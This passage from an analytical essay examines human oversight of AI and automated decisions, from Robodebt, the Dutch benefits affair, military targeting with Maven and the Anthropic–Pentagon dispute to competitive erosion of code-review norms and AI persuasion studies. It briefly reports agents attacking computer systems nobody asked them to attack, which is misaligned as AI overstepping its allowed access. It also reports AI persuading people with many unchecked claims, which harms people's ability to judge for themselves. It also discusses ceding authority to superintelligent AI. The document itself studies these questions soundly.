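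A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debts. The following year, an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Those who still worked for the government could lose pay or rank, but the most senior had already left. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the government approved the scheme, later became prime minister. Taxpayers have paid most of the bill, including a further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed to in 2025.

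### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority kept officials involved in its decisions, and the outcome was at least as bad. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why the model had scored those applications so highly. An official who sees a high score without reasons has little except suspicion to guide the review, which makes automation bias more likely.

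If parents had left out a signature or a small payment, the authority could demand back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It also refused many parents a repayment plan because it had labelled them fraudsters. Families lost homes and jobs, and some had children taken into care.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own legal advisers warned that it had acted wrongly, but the authority did not stop. Until 2019 the country's highest administrative court also accepted the all-or-nothing repayments, so parents who appealed usually lost. Reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and years of questions from the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, finally led to a parliamentary inquiry, which published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December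 2020.

Mark Rutte's government resigned over the report in January 2021. His party won the most seats in the March election, and he led a new cabinet as prime minister the next year. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority. The data-protection regulator fined it €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. Each wronged parent was entitled to at least €30,000, though many waited years for a full settlement.

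Neither scandal required advanced AI. Robodebt used simple division, and much of the Dutch harm came from a harsh reading of the law that officials could have applied without a computer. Automation mattered because it let agencies accuse far more people than their staff could listen to. A rule that a human must decide would have slowed Robodebt down, but the Dutch officials already satisfied it. Both groups of victims needed an official who could explain the accusation and withdraw it, and the agencies had made such a person hard to reach.

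### A prime minister's chatbot and an AI "minister"

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics worried about security and about whose views the chatbots would reflect. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

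By the standard of accountability, Kristersson had done little wrong, because he had kept the decisions for himself and was still due to face the voters in September 2026. The objection was closer to the one Niszczota and Antoniou's participants seemed to have, that some decisions are too personal to hand over even in part. Awkwardly, other politicians could avoid the same criticism by using chatbots without mentioning it.

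Albania went much further a month later. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the "minister" for public procurement and promised it would make government tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had previously helped people use the government's website. A minister can be questioned in parliament, dismissed or prosecuted, but these measures have no effect on software. The president's decree therefore made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so in effect he held the post himself.

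The harder question was who would control Diella. The state agency for information technology had developed it, and in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusation did not concern Diella's decisions, but it shows why corruption is still possible when software replaces a corruptible minister, since people still choose the software's rules, data and suppliers.

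### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, during early debates about weapons that pick and attack targets without further human input. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) explain that, for control to be meaningful, a person formally in the loop must also understand the system well enough to follow its actions as they happen, have the power to intervene, and answer for the outcome.

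American policy sets a looser standard. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target. Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets to people largely falls outside it. Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, a later secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

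Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks require consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. Recent drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase vague enough that governments can support it while disagreeing about what the context allows. The negotiators' mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, and the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year.

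Resolutions in the UN General Assembly need only a majority, and the votes show wide support for continuing work on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution to do so, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. A year later, the next resolution passed in committee with 156 votes, though the United States and Russia both voted against it. These resolutions are not binding, and the countries most able to build the weapons are among those opposed.

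### What the public objects to

Jungherr and colleagues' survey covered 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The polling firm Ipsos carried it out in January 2026, just before the war with Iran. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three did not involve lethal force: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting options for attack during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

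In every country, the last of these had the least support, and support fell most sharply when lethal force was combined with no human oversight. Even so, only the British average, 3.89 on a seven-point scale, was below the midpoint. The question described a defensive system, so an offensive one would probably have been less popular.

People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military uses. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support across the six uses together, and mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw greater risks in AI were, if anything, slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that rival countries would use it first. As with the nuclear taboo, these are the public's views, which may differ from those of the officers who make the decisions.

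The public therefore seems to object fairly clearly to killing without human oversight, but much less strongly to AI that finds the targets. An army could keep humans overseeing every killing and still give its officers more targets than they can check.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company's chief executive wrote on 26 February that the US military was already using Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use" and threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Officials also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production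 Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

Anthropic received the designation on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive said that the company would go to court, and that the designation applied only where customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and President Trump accused the company of putting American lives at risk.

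Both sides have a serious argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a company's managers, so it is odd for a supplier to decide what an army may do. On the other hand, "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and the main American restraint on autonomous weapons is a directive the Pentagon wrote for itself. Anthropic had also stated its conditions openly, which left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

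The courts have disagreed too. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at saboteurs and hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

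Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% had moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A presidential memo in June had also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a model that troops depend on. So far, Anthropic's refusal seems to have affected the Pentagon's choice of suppliers more than what it may do with AI.

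### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform made by Palantir.

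American databases listed the school's site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017, walls separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old record went into Maven, which listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

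Some of Maven's users expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, although Bloomberg's sources could not explain why. Palantir says it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the data. If both accounts are right, those users relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never promised.

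This version of events comes mostly from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven and other AI tools had played, and the Pentagon has given no public answer. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unreleased on 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

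A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Trump first blamed Iran for the strike and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

### A human decision at a thousand targets a day

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). He may well be right. Having a human make that decision would satisfy most of the public, judging by the nine-country survey, and would be consistent with the Pentagon's directive. But the person could have made it without having a real chance to notice the school.

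American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, which understates the time available to approve each target, since many people share such work and planners choose fixed targets in advance. But according to Torpey, work on target lists that used to take hours now took minutes, and the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmation.

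The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a short independent check might have saved it. If each check took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or roughly two working days for a team of ten. The group responsible for reducing civilian harm at Central Command, which ran the operation, used to have ten people. By the time of the war it had one, who would have needed about 21 working days. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

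A commander who cuts the staff who check targets and demands a larger opening assault has made a decision about the school, even if the commander never saw its name. If investigators look only for the person who gave final approval, they could turn that person into a moral crumple zone while those who set the pace escape blame. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets, and that mistakes will follow.

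Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said militaries don't get tools that help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule it out. The feature has reportedly caught some errors.

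## The cost of keeping people in charge, and the pressure of competition

The check that Palantir added to Maven is software, and it may catch mistakes that people miss. If an AI system spots more tumours than a radiologist, or causes fewer crashes than a driver, a rule that gives a person the last word can lead to deaths. In business, such a rule often costs money too, and a company that ignores it saves that money.

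### When a human veto makes decisions worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment, AI alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people helped by the AI with 69%. In another, people identified birds more accurately than the AI (81% against 73%), and the two together reached 90%.

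The AI in those experiments is now very old, but arithmetic shows why a veto is harder to justify when the AI is stronger. A reviewer improves the results only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI decides 95 cases in 100 correctly, and a reviewer fixes two of its five errors but also overrules four correct decisions. The total drops to 93. To improve on this AI, a reviewer who fixes 40% of its errors must wrongly overrule fewer than about 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI decides 99 cases in 100 correctly, that limit falls to about 0.4%.

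A large German study of breast screening supports keeping both radiologists and AI. Two radiologists read the scans of each of more than 460,000 women, with or without AI (Eisemann et al., 2025). With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. When a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look. These prompts led to the discovery of 204 cancers. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had marked as normal. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

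The results from driving favour the machine more strongly. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with the records of human drivers in the same cities (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. However, the company was assessing its own product. The distance was also too short to compare deaths alone, since American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles.

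Two events in December 2025 complicate this picture. A power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm first. The requests piled up and some cars blocked the street while they waited, so human oversight was part of the problem. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The company could be held accountable without anyone behind the wheel, because cameras on the buses had recorded the violations and a federal regulator could demand a fix.

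### The dispute of November 2026

Self-driving cars also featured in a public argument about how much people should hand over to AI. On 25 November, *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. In this view, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical, and people who accept that argument about safer cars should accept it elsewhere.

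Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference the same month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

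Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called AI governing society "a terrible idea". But he said that letting AI do more of the work in areas such as driving, designing a cancer drug and writing software is often desirable and would save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Even so, he would consider slowing some uses to protect jobs, and limiting AI's freedom to build its own successors. Axios stood by its report.

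Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. The accusation has some merit, since all these companies sell products that take over more and more work. It also applies partly to Anthropic, which publicly supports human control and sells the same kind of product.

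Amodei and Altman, then, say nearly the same thing about governing, but the line between a task and governing remains unsettled. Driving a car is clearly a task. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Many people would call that governing. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

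Some people in the industry expect a handover of control to AI without wanting one. In a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this expectation a "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He thinks people share it because a handover seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is a version of the lecture, published as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. The man did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived.

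In the tipping-share model's terms, such people expect x to be low, so they may give up a norm that most of them support. But neither Ball nor Teslo offers a survey, so nobody knows how common this resignation is.

### Good outcomes and self-rule

Self-rule has value apart from the outcomes it produces. The argument from self-driving cars leaves this out because it assumes that only the result matters. That is nearly true for passengers, who want to arrive alive and rarely care who drives. But suppose an AI system chooses which of a region's five hospitals to close. Even if it picks the one whose closure causes the fewest deaths, the residents still lose something if they had no say and cannot reverse the decision.

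Amodei appeals to the same value when he compares rule by AI with autocracy. Castro reports that Amodei argued that speed would not justify giving up self-determination, even if a central authority could decide more efficiently.

The hospital example also shows why "better" is harder to establish outside medicine and driving. Researchers can count crashes, but some residents might accept a slightly higher death rate to keep a maternity ward within half an hour's drive, and an AI system can't learn from records of past closures how much weight their wish deserves. People have to decide that among themselves before anyone can measure whether the AI decided well.

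However, self-rule does not justify every human veto. When a radiologist overrules an AI system, the radiologist exercises the power and the patient gains no control. The patient would have more control if they could choose a reading by the radiologist, the AI or both. Baumann and colleagues' scale of control misses this difference because it separates humans from machines but does not distinguish which humans decide. A norm that defends a professional's veto may benefit the profession more than the people it serves.

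People can also lose self-rule gradually, without any single handover. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A town could sensibly let AI forecast patient numbers, then draft the hospital budget, then list the options for closures. Each step is a task in Amodei's sense, but by the end the council may be voting on options it cannot evaluate.

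### Why such norms may only be stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues accept that keeping people in charge means giving up some of what AI could provide. This is the starting point of their argument that norms and similar measures will mostly be stopgaps.

1. Limiting AI's influence often means giving up something of value, such as a cheaper service or a faster decision.
2. The more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Companies may delegate authority to AI whatever the letter or spirit of the law.
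3. Those who evade the limit gain on those who respect it. A company that keeps strict human oversight could fall so far behind that it can no longer compete.
4. Countries face the same problem. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that success depends on international coordination, while the pressure against it is growing. They still think stopgaps may be important steps towards more robust solutions. Armies face similar pressure, because their rivals may not wait for a human decision.

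Expecting AI to replace people can make human oversight more expensive before AI has replaced anyone. If a hospital expects AI to read its scans in ten years, it has less reason to train radiologists now, and young doctors have less reason to choose the field. With fewer radiologists, human review costs more, which strengthens the case for doing without it. Employers also pay taxes and meet safety rules when they hire people, and few equivalent costs apply to AI.

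The second step is the strongest, and it matches the history of the motor car, where the old norm of the street failed because obeying it meant driving slowly. The third is less certain because it assumes that oversight costs a company more than it saves. A bank could lose more from one mistake by its AI agents than it would have spent on enough reviewers to catch it. But competition rewards what customers and investors can see, and they may see the cost of review long before the benefit.

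### Adding rivals to the model

Rivals affect the software team's tipping share, c/(v·s), through c, the effort that skipping a review saves. If other companies skip reviews and ship faster, the team's managers will tighten deadlines, and an hour spent reading becomes more costly to the programmer. Let y be the share of rivals who also review their agents' code, and let

c = 3 + 4(1 − y)

with v = 0.6 and s = 10, as in the ordinary case.

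| Rivals who review (y) | c | Tipping share | Readers needed in a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Half | 5 | 0.83 | 17 |
| None | 7 | 1.17 | More than the team has |

The norm cannot be sustained once fewer than a quarter of rivals review, because c then exceeds 6, the most a programmer can expect to lose by skipping review. This can happen even if the programmers' own opinions stay the same.

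If the norm of reading agents' changes collapses at one company, it can also collapse at the others. Imagine five competing companies, each with a team of 20 programmers, of whom 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20 read the changes. The first team is just below the tipping share of 0.5, so its norm collapses. For each of the other four, only three of its four rivals still review changes, which raises the number of readers it needs to 14. The second team has only 12, so its norm collapses too. The third team then needs 17 readers and has 15. After it fails, the fourth team also falls short, and then the fifth, where everyone had been reading. With two more readers at the first company, the norm would have survived at all five.

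If the team discovers every skipped review, the tipping share is 0.7 even when no rivals review, so 15 readers are enough. The value of 4 for the effect of competition is as arbitrary as the others, and it would be lower where customers value careful work or unread code causes expensive failures.

### What AI companies have done to restrain themselves

AI companies faced a version of this problem in 2026 when they discussed slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He warned that commercial incentives can cause "a race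 to the bottom". Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators employee-like access, but common limits on the pace of progress would need the whole industry to take part.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Altman said the work could begin without one.

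According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to an agreement that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. But in July senior employees of several leading companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, a company may slow down only on its own, which is what its own staff find hardest. In the model, each company would have to decide without any assurance about y.

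The lawsuit still raises a fair concern about accountability. Companies that agree on a pace for safety could use the same agreement to avoid competing, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption, which would leave the decision to people who answer to voters. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that President Trump initially rejected calls for regulation, but that a later White House accord supported steps similar to embedded evaluators.

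Anthropic then chose on its own to slow one part of its work. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to such work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.

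Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in the AI race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect. In their model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They estimate that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which they estimate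 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and from people who want AI research to pause as soon as possible. They also measure only time, and better security could prevent the theft of an AI model even if the model arrives on schedule. If the forecast is roughly right, Anthropic was able to delay alone partly because the delay gave its rivals so little advantage. A longer pause in research would gain more time but be much harder to sustain alone.

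Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not punish the company for the delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have judged the delay harmless.

Amodei argues that competition can spread restraint, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people choose a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the model, losing recruits is a sanction on companies that do not follow the norm, and each company that adopts it raises y for the rest. Amodei heads Anthropic, which benefits from this account, and he gives no figures. This pressure works best for practices that recruits care about and that cost little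 to copy.

Lifland doubts that American companies could slow down enough by themselves, even if they all agreed to. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both think that rivals who do not slow down limit what restraint can achieve.

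### Whether slow institutions give the norm time

The argument from competition assumes that a company can quickly turn better AI into an advantage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute this. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it.

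If they are right, a rival that drops human review gains less in the short run. Suppose slow customers and regulators reduce the effect of competition in the model from 4 to 1. Then c is only 4 even if no rivals review, and the tipping share is 0.67, so the team can keep its norm with 14 readers out of 20.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Where that gap persists, a company that removes its human reviewers may produce poor work. But AI is advancing quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

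They do not want to protect every human role. They list professional norms among the bottlenecks and criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed and make technology fit around them. Their examples of harmful resistance include opposition to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They would ask whether a safeguard still does its job and whether people could do that job faster, as with drug testing. By that standard, a hospital should keep a second reading if it finds cancers, but drop a required signature if nobody has time to check what they are signing.

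Slow institutions provide much more time in some fields than in others. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients alone has to deal with regulators, insurers and its own doctors, which may take years. The software team's managers could drop the reading rule immediately, and their customers might not find out until something broke.

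## How AI changes the culture that is meant to restrain it

If the software team's managers drop the reading rule, the programmers may object, depending on what they think of unread code and what they believe their colleagues think of it. They form these views largely from what other people write and say in project discussions, blog posts and messages. AI now drafts some of that writing, summarises it, and answers questions that programmers used to ask one another. It therefore helps to form the beliefs that support a norm limiting AI.

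### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of competing "variants", such as recipes, songs, moral rules and ideologies. A variant survives if people adopt it and pass it on, whether or not it is good for them. An ideology, for example, can spread by exploiting people's fears. But every variant has so far depended on people to survive, which gave them some protection against harmful ones. Useful practices often spread because the communities that adopted them did well, and practices that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it.

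AI weakens this protection because it can create cultural variants, choose among them and spread them without people. A variant might then succeed because AI systems process it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and later models were trained on those texts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in Llama 3.1, a model from another company. Sydney is only a partial example, because people did much of the spreading.

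*AI-AI Bias* (2024), which Kulveit co-wrote, found that language models choosing between texts about products and research papers mostly favoured those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over those written by humans. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), detected no extra preference for a model's own writing, so the models seem to prefer machine-written text in general. These models are old, but if an editor used AI with that preference to choose which essays to publish, a human-written case for keeping people in charge could lose because of its style.

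Speed is a separate danger. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies took decades to develop cultural "antibodies", or learned defences, against spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI can produce and test new variants much faster than people can learn which ones harm them, whereas the norms against drunk driving and indoor smoking developed around products that hardly changed.

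### How far AI can move opinions

AI can now persuade people better than very skilled humans can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions. AI moved those views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, who had picked the topics and prepared for them, by 8.3.

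The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

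In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new chance to give about four and a half months later. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

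Those participants had signed up for a conversation with someone who might try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for 3,160 people to use and tested persuasion hidden in everyday conversations. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no effect, though a finer scale detected a slight shift. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

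The hidden campaign had few chances to promote basic income. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news to encourage the topic. Users in this group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The gap between the 1-point and 21-point effects probably overstates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the larger effect immediately after the conversation.

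This result is fairly reassuring about the risk that a company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue against human oversight. But users may discuss AI with a chatbot more often than they discuss basic income, and the experiment did not test changes to the model's training, which a company could also make.

Both studies measured opinions, and one also measured donations. The researchers did not ask what participants thought other people do or approve of, so the studies did not measure norms. A programmer may be persuaded by an AI that code reviews waste time but still read every change if colleagues expect it.

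### What people think others believe

AI writing tools may affect norms more directly, because people often infer what others approve of from what those others write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing which was which.

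When writers used AI, readers rated them 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Readers also saw less difference between writers on 22 of the 29 characteristics they rated. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about these distortions made no clear difference to how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

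AI can also push many people's writing in the same direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked a small language model to improve posts on contested topics, including 400 about feminism. On average, its versions were more favourable to the subject than the originals on every topic except atheism. If many people used that model, public discussion would appear to shift without anyone changing their mind.

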